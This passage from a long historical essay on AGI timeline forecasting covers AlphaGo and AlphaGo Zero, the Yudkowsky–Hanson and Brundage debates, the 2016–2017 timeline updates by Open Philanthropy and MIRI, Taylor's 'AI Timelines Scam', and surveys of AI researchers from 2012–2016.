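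A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences. The same calculation for chess, with 35 legal moves and a length of 80, gives about 10^124. No computer can search either game exhaustively, so a program has to consider only some of the moves at each turn and judge unfinished positions instead of following every sequence to the end. Chess programmers could write a serviceable rule for judging positions by hand, but nobody had managed to write one for Go.

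Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained neural networks for both jobs. They first trained a policy network, which takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from games between people on an online server. It learnt to predict the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against older versions of itself, and the team adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulated games before each move.

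The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team first trained it on whole human games, it memorised the outcomes, because positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result. The team nearly eliminated this overfitting by having the improved policy network play itself and taking a single position from each of 30 million games.

Tree search combined the networks. AlphaGo built up a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, and at each branch it followed the move with the highest value of

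*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* the probability from the policy network and *N* the number of earlier visits. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 5. A move with an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and nine visits scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A move with an average of 0.3, a probability of 0.2 and one visit scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so AlphaGo looks at the less explored move next. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and its average result counts for more.

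When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways. The value network gave a number between −1 and 1, and a much faster and cruder policy played the game out to the end, which gave −1 for a loss or 1 for a win. AlphaGo averaged the two and used the result to update its estimates of the moves leading to that position. After the last simulation, it played the move it had visited most often.

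In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in a formal match, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. A single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. DeepMind kept the match with Fan secret until its paper appeared in January 2016, then announced the challenge to Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Lee won only the fourth game. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, put the live internet audience for Lee's match in the tens of millions.

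### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which described a version of AlphaGo trained without any human games. They also removed the fast playouts and the hand-designed inputs, leaving only the positions of the stones as input. A single network replaced the earlier two and produced both move probabilities **p** and an estimate *v* of the result. The program kept the rules of Go and the tree search.

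Training started from random weights. The program played itself, searching before every move, and the team then adjusted the network to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result *z* and the prediction. The second trains the network to match **π**, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and the third keeps the weights *θ* small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent and 60 per cent of the search's visits go to that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 60 per cent. Search generally finds better moves than the network alone, so at every stage the network learned from slightly better play than its own, and the improved network then made the next search stronger.

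After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was playing better than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Hassabis had guessed in March 2016 that learning from scratch might take a few months. The team also trained an identical network on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

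A longer run of 40 days produced the final program. The table lists the Elo ratings of this program and its predecessors. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Version | Best-known result | Learnt from human games | Hardware in the rating tournament | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 48 of Google's own AI chips | 3,739 |
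| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 of Google's own AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | No | 4 of Google's own AI chips | 5,185 |

Training AlphaGo Zero took more computation than its short training time and four chips suggest. The four chips were only for playing matches. In its three-day training run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 150 moves a game, playing them one after another would have taken more than nine years, so DeepMind must have run the equivalent of over a thousand games at once.

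### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Yudkowsky responded to the Fan Hui result in a January 2016 Facebook post, which the Hubski commenter user-inactivated copied out at length. People sometimes asked him for signs that the remaining time might be short, and he wrote that this result was one, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars. He had already told people in private that a neural program playing Go far above the trend would be a warning.

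His argument was more about AlphaGo's method than about Go. Chess-style search copes badly with Go, while human masters learn to play it largely by intuition, which he attributed to a learning algorithm in the cortex that generalises well. AlphaGo's networks could match the best older programs without any search, which looked like the same kind of intuition. DeepMind had also trained a single design to play dozens of Atari games. He thought these results together might mean that researchers were getting into the range of algorithms that generalise as the cortex does. He was revising his view of how complicated human intelligence is, not predicting that deep learning itself would lead all the way to AGI. He named a sudden jump in machine programming as a possible next sign.

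The post gave no new median date, so it is unknown how far his estimate moved from 2035. It repeated the claim that AI had mastered Go at least a decade ahead of trend, which was the weakest part of the argument because the forecasts were so thin.

Some specialists shared his sense that the method was new. One of the researchers quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) rated AlphaGo above Deep Blue as an advance in machine learning because it combined deep learning with search, though Deep Blue had beaten a stronger human than AlphaGo had at that point. But the computer scientist Michael Littman, in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016), called even the victory over Lee a relatively narrow achievement.

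Ilya Shpitser, who worked on machine learning and joined the risk community's online discussions, thought the result should move timelines "very little in a sooner direction". He saw it as one more case of someone getting a complicated system to work. He also complained that people were changing their minds because Yudkowsky had told them to. One of them replied that Yudkowsky had made a good argument, which they were taking into account.

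### Hardware, effort and the earlier trend

Brundage published his analysis at the end of February, between the two matches. He thought AlphaGo was impressive, but that people should be at least slightly less surprised by it after accounting for the resources DeepMind put into it.

The largest adjustment was for hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, and the same program's rating ranged from about 2,200, which is amateur strength, to well over 3,000, which is professional. The largest configuration used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, which used none. Nobody had run Crazy Stone on a cluster like DeepMind's, so nobody knew how much of AlphaGo's lead came from better algorithms.

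DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, including leading experts on computer Go, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. Facebook's program also used neural networks, which had improved it by two or three dan in a few months. A new version of Zen, another established program, had briefly reached the seventh amateur dan in January. Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 was one year off. Brundage conceded that the trend had slowed after 2011 and that an update in early 2015 would probably have given a later date, but he doubted that the date would have been ten years away.

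This is a good reply to the claim that computers mastered Go a decade early, but a weaker one to the claim that time might be short, because it makes progress depend on things a rich company can buy. Muehlhauser had discounted hardware trends in 2013, but AlphaGo went from amateur to professional strength on hardware alone. Brundage recognized this, writing that "human-level" was not a magical stopping point and that deep reinforcement learning seemed to scale well. He also extrapolated the relationship between graphics chips and ratings to the roughly five minutes per move that AlphaGo would have in Seoul. This gave it a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's, before any improvement in the algorithm.

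He did not know how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. If self-play alone ever proved sufficient, he wrote, people should raise their estimate of how general and scalable the methods were. AlphaGo Zero met that condition twenty months later.

Brundage objected most sharply to Yudkowsky's inference from a general method to general intelligence. DeepMind's Atari design could learn many games, but each trained copy played only one. Progress so far, in Brundage's words, was towards "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general system would have to apply what it learnt in one task to another, which researchers call transfer learning, and he thought this field had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

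### Hanson and the shape of progress

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how unevenly progress would come. In 2008 they had debated "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a deep insight could pull far ahead. Hanson expected capable AI to come from many firms that shared tools and specialised parts, with none far ahead of the others.

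During the match in Seoul, Yudkowsky argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that AlphaGo supported his side of the dispute. He pointed out that DeepMind had not traded components with the companies that sold Go programs. It had kept the widely known idea of Monte Carlo tree search, built most of the rest from scratch, and overtaken everyone. He also thought that programs spend very little time near the human level as they improve, and joked that AI had matched the best Go players for "a week in late January".

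The joke holds only for the top of the scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, so programs took more than four decades to climb through the amateur ranks. He had also read AlphaGo's strange moves as too deep for people to follow, but it then lost the fourth game partly through bad moves. He added a note saying that the loss had at least partially invalidated the post, and that flawed machines might go on losing to people for longer than he had thought.

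Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* (2016) that a Go program was an ordinary product. A small team in a single firm often makes a big jump with one product, including software, while whole nations grow much more steadily because their growth combines the work of many teams. An AGI would need competence across almost every mental task that matters to an economy. That makes it more like a nation than a product, so he expected it to come from many teams in many firms. He asked anyone who thought AI software was different to compile a dataset of software projects and show that some group of AI programs combined unusual breadth with unusually large jumps.

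The request was fair, but it meant that no single narrow success, however sudden, could count for much against Hanson. Yudkowsky (2017) pressed this point in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. He argued that accumulated human knowledge was supposed to be the barrier to rapid gains, and that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of it and improved. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But if Hanson's case now depended on the real world containing facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly, Yudkowsky wanted someone to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of both men's predictions across the debate, judged that Hanson "probably does a little better", though the result could be anything from a draw to a clear win for him.

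None of this determines when AGI will be built, since someone could expect a single laboratory to build it in 2080 or a whole industry to build it by 2030.

### What forecasters expected of the match

A later dispute was about how much AlphaGo had surprised good forecasters. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee, and that he had bet alongside them and lost. The story served as evidence that even the best forecasters fail to predict sudden jumps in AI.

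A reader found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was 65 per cent on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64 per cent on Metaculus, a similar site. The Good Judgment Open estimate had been fairly stable since early February. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on either site, and that he remembered the superforecasters in particular being near 20 per cent. He could point to one such forecast. On Metaculus, a fair number of users had chosen 20 per cent, but more than four in five had chosen a higher figure.

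He probably remembers the bet correctly, since he had already written in 2017 that he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains. There is little evidence for the claim about superforecasters as a group. One defender argued that the timing hardly mattered, because forecasters had still raised their estimates sharply, only earlier, when DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result. That news does seem to have surprised Metaculus users, but their question covered only 2016, and a person can expect a breakthrough within a few years while giving it a low chance in any particular year.

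The main surprise was therefore AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, announced in January. A forecaster who had taken that result into account would have learnt relatively little from the win over Lee Sedol in March.

### How far one game can move a timeline

Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gives a 25 per cent chance that known methods, with enough computing power, will lead to AGI. She gives AGI a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 if they will and a 10 per cent chance if they won't, or 25 per cent overall. Then a program masters Go. If she had thought this twice as likely in a world where known methods are enough, say 60 per cent against 30, her estimate that they are enough rises to 40 per cent, and her chance of AGI by 2040 rises to 34 per cent. If she instead agrees with Brundage that enough chips and experts would probably have beaten Go either way, and had put the figures at 60 and 50, her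 chance of AGI by 2040 rises only to 27 per cent.

How much the match should have changed her view depends on a judgement about Go that the match could not settle. AlphaGo Zero should have changed her view further, because it learned Go without human games. Before 2017 she could reasonably believe that a program needed those games to get started, even if it could then improve by playing itself.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly revised his views at the end of 2017. In *Quickies*, he wrote that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that deep learning and reinforcement learning would work so well with only faster computers and more data. His examples included beating all humans at Go without training on a human game. He now thought it plausible that civilisation, if it survived the next century, would eventually have to deal with intelligences greater than its own. But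 he gave no date, and said he did not know how much of human ability machines would match with a few more orders of magnitude in processing power.

AlphaGo Zero's training formula requires *z*, an exact and automatic result for who won each game. Its search requires a perfect simulator, so that the program can try a move and see the resulting board without consequences. A company can run millions of Go games this way, but it cannot run a million trial versions of a court case or a business plan, and people may disagree for years about whether one succeeded. Go therefore offered almost no evidence on whether learning systems could do well without such a score.

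Brundage's forecasts for 2017, which he reviewed in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), show the difference on a small scale. He correctly predicted, by extending a curve, that the best median score on Atari games would reach 300 to 500 per cent of a human tester's, although the program that got there used far more computing power than its predecessors. He also gave a 70 per cent chance to superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare, and the same chance to impressive progress in transfer learning, but neither happened that year.

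## Why MIRI and Open Philanthropy changed their estimates in 2016 and 2017

Two of the central organisations in the AI risk community published new views on timelines within about a year of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. In spring 2017 MIRI announced that its researchers now gave AGI a moderately higher chance of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Neither organisation published a median date or its earlier estimate.

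### Karnofsky's 10 per cent

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would lead to an estimate of at least 10 per cent for the chance of transformative AI by 2036, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1 per cent.

He would count AI as transformative if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. It would also qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other revolutionary technology, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons changed the world on the same scale. Because any one of these would be enough, he expected more paths to lead to transformative AI than to AGI.

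Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10 per cent over 20 years is compatible with a very late median. At 10 per cent, a constant yearly chance would be about half a per cent, and the median date would be about 2148. Fallenstein and Mennen's 2013 model, which assumed almost nothing about AI, gives a 25 per cent chance of a clear sign of human-level AI over a 20-year period. Karnofsky's estimate was therefore not especially bold, but a large funder was about to act on it.

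He put little weight on comparisons between computers and the brain, or on surveys, because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He relied mainly on long conversations with three friends who were machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been drafting a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not yet. Three other early-career researchers joined them, and the group discussed what research might solve each problem.

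The list of problems did not look especially long. Many might share solutions or yield to better deep learning, and none clearly required decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. Some, such as learning without labelled examples, might still be hard enough to slow the whole field. Together, the group's views suggested a chance of 10 per cent or more.

Recent results mattered because people disagreed about how many separate inventions a very capable system would need. Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that reading scientific papers, choosing a good question and designing an experiment would each require a different algorithm. Others thought that a few methods, slightly adapted, might handle all of these tasks. Karnofsky thought neither neuroscience nor AI research could settle the question, but deep learning had strengthened the case for a few general methods.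 On a standard speech-recognition test, for example, deep networks cut the error rate from about 24 to 16 per cent in 2011, and it fell to about 8 per cent by 2015. He thought it was a real possibility that deep learning and one to three further advances of similar generality would be enough for transformative AI.

He was doing more than declining to rule AI out. He named findings that would have lowered his estimate, including a longer and more varied list of problems, more pessimistic advisers, and hardware that was still decades from matching the brain. He also gave examples of developments he thought had at most a 5 per cent chance in the same 20 years, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat.

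But outsiders could not check the most important part of Karnofsky's case, because the list was unpublished and the conversations were private. He did not expect to convince many readers. His advisers were a small group of friends who worked in the field whose prospects they were judging, and he tried to correct for this by seeking out sceptics. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post, reports that Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with other researchers and held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

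Karnofsky gave a fuller timeline in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His minimum for 2036 had not changed since 2016.

### How the estimate affected grants

Karnofsky took AI risk seriously before he changed his timeline. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that he had assumed for years that AI experts had good reasons for ignoring MIRI. Then *Superintelligence* got a better reception than he expected, he found the published criticisms weak, and reports from the Puerto Rico conference suggested that the experts weren't holding back a strong counterargument. By early 2015 he believed that the alignment problem was a real risk. During that year, he "significantly changed" his mind about how soon to expect transformative AI.

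Deep learning had also affected his view of the risk itself. In 2012 he had criticised MIRI for assuming that advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts to achieve a goal, when it might be a "tool" that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Progress in reinforcement learning suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep networks also made it seem much harder to see how a system reached its answers. Both conclusions concern the kind of AI to expect and would matter just as much if it arrived in 2100.

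Karnofsky wrote that he would have kept AI risk as a focus area even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, but would not have ranked it so highly. The possibility that such AI was only 20 years away also weakened his earlier objection that technical safety work would be wasted because advanced AI would use methods very different from current ones. He also dropped that objection because discussions of particular technical problems had persuaded him that a good deal of work was worth doing whatever the timeline.

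Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI risk grants in 2016, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. About half went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the other large grants went to a machine-learning institute in Montreal and the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's grants across all causes grew from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, so its AI budget would probably have grown somewhat even without any change in timelines.

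The link is clearer in a grant to OpenAI, a research organisation founded in 2015 to build safe AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $30 million over three years, in a partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. One reason was that AI risk would be disproportionately important if transformative AI came within 20 years. Open Philanthropy thought that OpenAI would probably have far more influence in that case than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

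Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, a third of the yearly sum it had considered. It reported a strong consensus among its advisers that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The theory would have time to mature if deep learning took much longer, and it might better fit some other design, even one that succeeded within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still renewed its support in 2017, with $3.75 million over three years.

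### MIRI's update of 2017

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* presented the thinking of Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as its director. Senior staff had reassessed their timelines, and MIRI gave four examples of the evidence that had moved them:

- AI research was visibly more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably take it up.
- Researchers were more willing to think about general intelligence, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed to build it.
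- Research groups associated with AGI showed much clearer signs of being profitable.
- Successes like AlphaGo suggested that machines could beat the best people in such domains more easily than expected, without new conceptual breakthroughs.

Only the point about AlphaGo concerns what machines could do. MIRI was struck by how few obstacles existing techniques had met when researchers scaled them up to Go, which people find very hard, though it did not regard the program as a great conceptual advance. Seeing so few obstacles lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs machines would need to rival people at other tasks. Brundage's evidence that AlphaGo owed much of its strength to hardware fits this view of the program well.

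The other three points, which concern people and money, overlap heavily because profits attract funding and funding attracts researchers. Counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate their weight. Muehlhauser had noticed the same investment boom in 2015 and still gave a very wide interval.

MIRI described the size of the change only in words. On average, its research staff assigned "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They had reached no consensus, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by then. This description would fit a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 30 to 40.

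The average estimate at MIRI in 2017 was therefore probably no earlier than Yudkowsky's 2013 median of about 2035. The update may have happened mostly because his colleagues' estimates moved closer to his.

MIRI concluded that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field, so its relationships with existing ones mattered more. It would also have to favour research likely to produce useful results in time. MIRI said it was already making both changes for other reasons and would now make them faster. It also worried that its own results might help others build AGI sooner, and planned to keep some exploratory work private.

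### When AGI arrives and what kind it is

MIRI also wrote in the update that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to share features with present-day machine learning, since researchers would have less time to replace current methods.

This effect can be small. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of resembling the machine learning of 2017 if it arrives before 2035, and a 30 per cent chance if it arrives later. If she gives a 30 per cent chance to arrival before 2035, her overall chance of a resemblance is 45 per cent. Increasing the chance of early arrival to 40 per cent raises her overall chance only to 50 per cent. A larger change in her view of AGI's design would have to come from evidence about the methods themselves.

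AGI could come sooner without resembling current systems. More money and more talented researchers might lead to a method nobody had tried in 2017, and three of MIRI's four points support that possibility just as well as they support faster progress in deep learning. Conversely, someone might become convinced that deep learning will lead to AGI but conclude that it needs computers nobody will have until 2070, which could even move their median estimate later. Legg, who had long expected AGI to rely on learning, kept his median at 2028 throughout.

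AlphaGo is hard to classify because it bears on both when advanced AI will arrive and what it will look like. If known techniques can go further than expected, researchers need fewer new ideas, so the wait is shorter and there is less reason to think the final system will look unfamiliar.

If advanced AI is expected sooner, researchers should choose projects that finish sooner, but these could be in mathematics. Expecting it to be built from neural networks is a reason to study them, though not a reason to hurry. MIRI and Open Philanthropy changed their views on both the date and the design, so when either showed more interest in machine-learning research, the new date was at most part of the reason.

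### The fire alarm essay

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" against waiting for a clear sign that AGI was near before working on alignment. He offered no new date for AGI.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. It works because everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because people could always dispute what a result such as AlphaGo meant.

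People who wanted to wait usually said that AGI was decades away. Yudkowsky replied that experts had said the same about other technologies shortly before they arrived. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. When experts cannot see how to build something, their experience is much the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

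He gave two further reasons to distrust such forecasts. First, progress depends on the people who know most, and most experts are not working on the leading project. Second, researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard the work feels today ignore that their tools keep improving. When he asked people on Twitter how old a result in neural networks had to be before one student could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

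A forecast that is usually right can still be weak evidence. Suppose experts call a technology "decades away" 90 per cent of the time when it is decades away, and 80 per cent of the time when it is only five years away. Someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance of being five years away should lower that only to 9 per cent after hearing the experts say "decades away".

The examples of Wright and Fermi do not show how often experts wrongly think a technology is far off, since Yudkowsky chose cases in which it soon arrived. Karnofsky had found at least one period, before the mid-1970s, when AI researchers expected much faster progress than occurred. The argument also applies to forecasts of early dates, as Yudkowsky accepted when he wrote that nobody could predict the timing well, so it supports a wide range of dates. Someone who was sure that AGI was at least fifty years off should have shifted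 some probability to earlier dates, but Muehlhauser's interval was already wide enough.

Yudkowsky also described an informal test of how much thought lay behind confident forecasts. At a conference, most members of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage within two years.

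After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other concerned Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve with common sense, such as "the cup would not fit in the box because it was too wide". Programs were getting 50 to 60 per cent of these right, and one panellist was quite confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 per cent within two years. Within months, a new program had reached about 70 per cent. The prediction held for the two years, but a language model passed 90 per cent later in 2019.

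Yudkowsky cared more about the panel's silence than about its answers, because he thought that anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should have a ready list of easier things to rule out for two years. This is a fair challenge to the panel's confidence, but a person can think that AGI needs many separate advances without knowing which narrow task AI will master next. The test counts most heavily against people who claimed to know in detail what current methods could not do.

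In her 2021 reply, "Beyond fire alarms", Grace agreed that people are often less cautious when others are watching, but she doubted that alarms work mainly by creating common knowledge. People often ignore real fire alarms. When they do leave, it may be because the alarm gives nervous people an excuse or carries some authority. Such effects can come in degrees, and people worried about AI could already point to respected researchers who shared their concern. Grace also found no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change or the ozone hole. Evidence accumulated, and some people spoke up early despite the embarrassment. The Puerto Rico conference fits her account because it made the risk easier to discuss in public without any agreement that AGI was near.

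### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that social pressures were pushing published timelines earlier. Despite the title, she thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying.

She first argued that leaders of AI projects have a financial reason to name early dates, because a project is worth more to funders if it might succeed soon. In 2009, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won more than a billion euros from the European Union but failed to produce the simulation. In the 1980s, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat from a Japanese AI programme to get more money from their own government.

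Taylor also objected to secrecy. She described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but withheld many of its reasons because they would help people build it faster, so outsiders could not test the claim. Finally, she argued that the field punished its critics. AI researchers had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965. In 2018 researchers told Marcus that he should propose an alternative to deep learning or make his case through academic papers. Taylor reasoned that if only people with their own plan for AGI may criticise the current one, every accepted view will include some plan that might work soon.

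Her argument fits the statements of 2016 and 2017 unevenly. Karnofsky was giving money away, so he did not need an early date to raise it, but he relied on advisers whose field stood to gain, and two of them worked at the organisation that received his largest AI grant. Her point about funding fits MIRI better, because it depended on donors. Her point about secrecy fits Karnofsky better, because his most important evidence was a document he could not share, while MIRI listed four public reasons, though it said the list was far from complete.

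Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, objected in the comments to calling honest but biased reasoning a "lie" or a "scam". He later argued in "Against Lie Inflation" that a word covering every unconscious bias could no longer be used to single out actual liars. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI, but said this did not make the opposite view correct. He added that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits. He also thought that a profession might want criticism to go through its own channels for reasons other than hiding the truth.

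His strongest objection was that Taylor had considered pressures in only one direction. He compared this to listing the biases that lead people to support the Democratic Party and calling the party a scam, which would teach readers little without a similar list for the Republicans. He suggested asking AI researchers which views they would feel uncomfortable expressing. Taylor answered that courts hear each side's case separately, and that she could not have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates without lying.

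Other readers supplied some of that missing case. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other leading researchers had said publicly that AGI was far away. People who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, also had reason to sound cautious. Zachary Lipton, whom Taylor had quoted as a critic of Marcus, wrote that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus. His objection to Marcus can hardly have come from a wish to protect short timelines, so Taylor's evidence about critics is weak. Alexander was right that Taylor had shown that some pressures existed, but not which way they pushed on balance.

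Taylor also wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found merit in the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon. She largely agreed with Marcus about the limits of deep learning. In an accompanying document, she gave a 99 per cent chance that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train a human-level system would be over 10,000 times the number of games of Go needed to train AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. One reader put the chance nearer 50 per cent and asked why she was so confident.

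Later progress counts heavily against this part of her case. Deep learning systems went on to write software and solve hard mathematical problems, which take kinds of reasoning that sceptics had said would need a different approach. One commenter who had feared in 2019 that the hype would collapse wrote six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that its promoters had been right about the direction.

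None of this shows whether funding and secrecy distorted the 2016 and 2017 estimates. A forecaster can give an early date for bad reasons and still be right, and outsiders could not check Karnofsky's unpublished evidence in 2016, no matter how accurate his forecast later proved. Measuring any distortion would require comparing researchers' public and private statements, as Alexander's proposed survey might have done.

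## What surveys of AI researchers recorded

Karnofsky relied on a few friends, and MIRI reported the views of its own staff, but most people who built learning systems belonged to neither group. Several teams surveyed these researchers about when machines would match human workers, and the answers did not shift towards earlier dates between 2012 and 2020. The median date was about 2060 in large surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and did not fall until 2023, when it was 2047.

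### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began polling in November 2012, shortly after AlexNet's win, and contacted their last group in May 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

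| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

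Attendees of the AGI conferences strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. They supplied 42 per cent of the replies and gave the earliest median. They had come to Oxford because they thought AI research should aim at general intelligence again. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who were closer to the mainstream, both gave a median of 2050, but only 55 people from the two groups replied.

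Some publications give 2040 for the most-cited authors too. One is AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which lists the same three dates for that group as for all the groups combined. It also gives the philosophy conference's response rate as 43 per cent, but 43 was the number of people who replied, and the rate was 49 per cent. Both look like copying errors, so 2050 is the better figure.

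People who think high-level machine intelligence is a confused idea may not bother to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused and called the questionnaire biased. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them, chosen at random, by email and got three more answers. The two from most-cited authors were earlier than their group's median, but three answers are too few to show whether non-respondents differed overall. Among those who did reply, seven ticked "never" for the 50 per cent date and 28 for the 90 per cent date. The published medians exclude these answers.

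The poll also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could tick several. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent, 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, and a third chose methods not yet known. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between these choices and when respondents expected HLMI. The main survey of 2016 did not repeat the question, so it cannot show how far AlexNet and AlphaGo changed researchers' minds about neural networks.

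### The survey of 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) responded. The survey ran in May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than the earlier poll had, requiring that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

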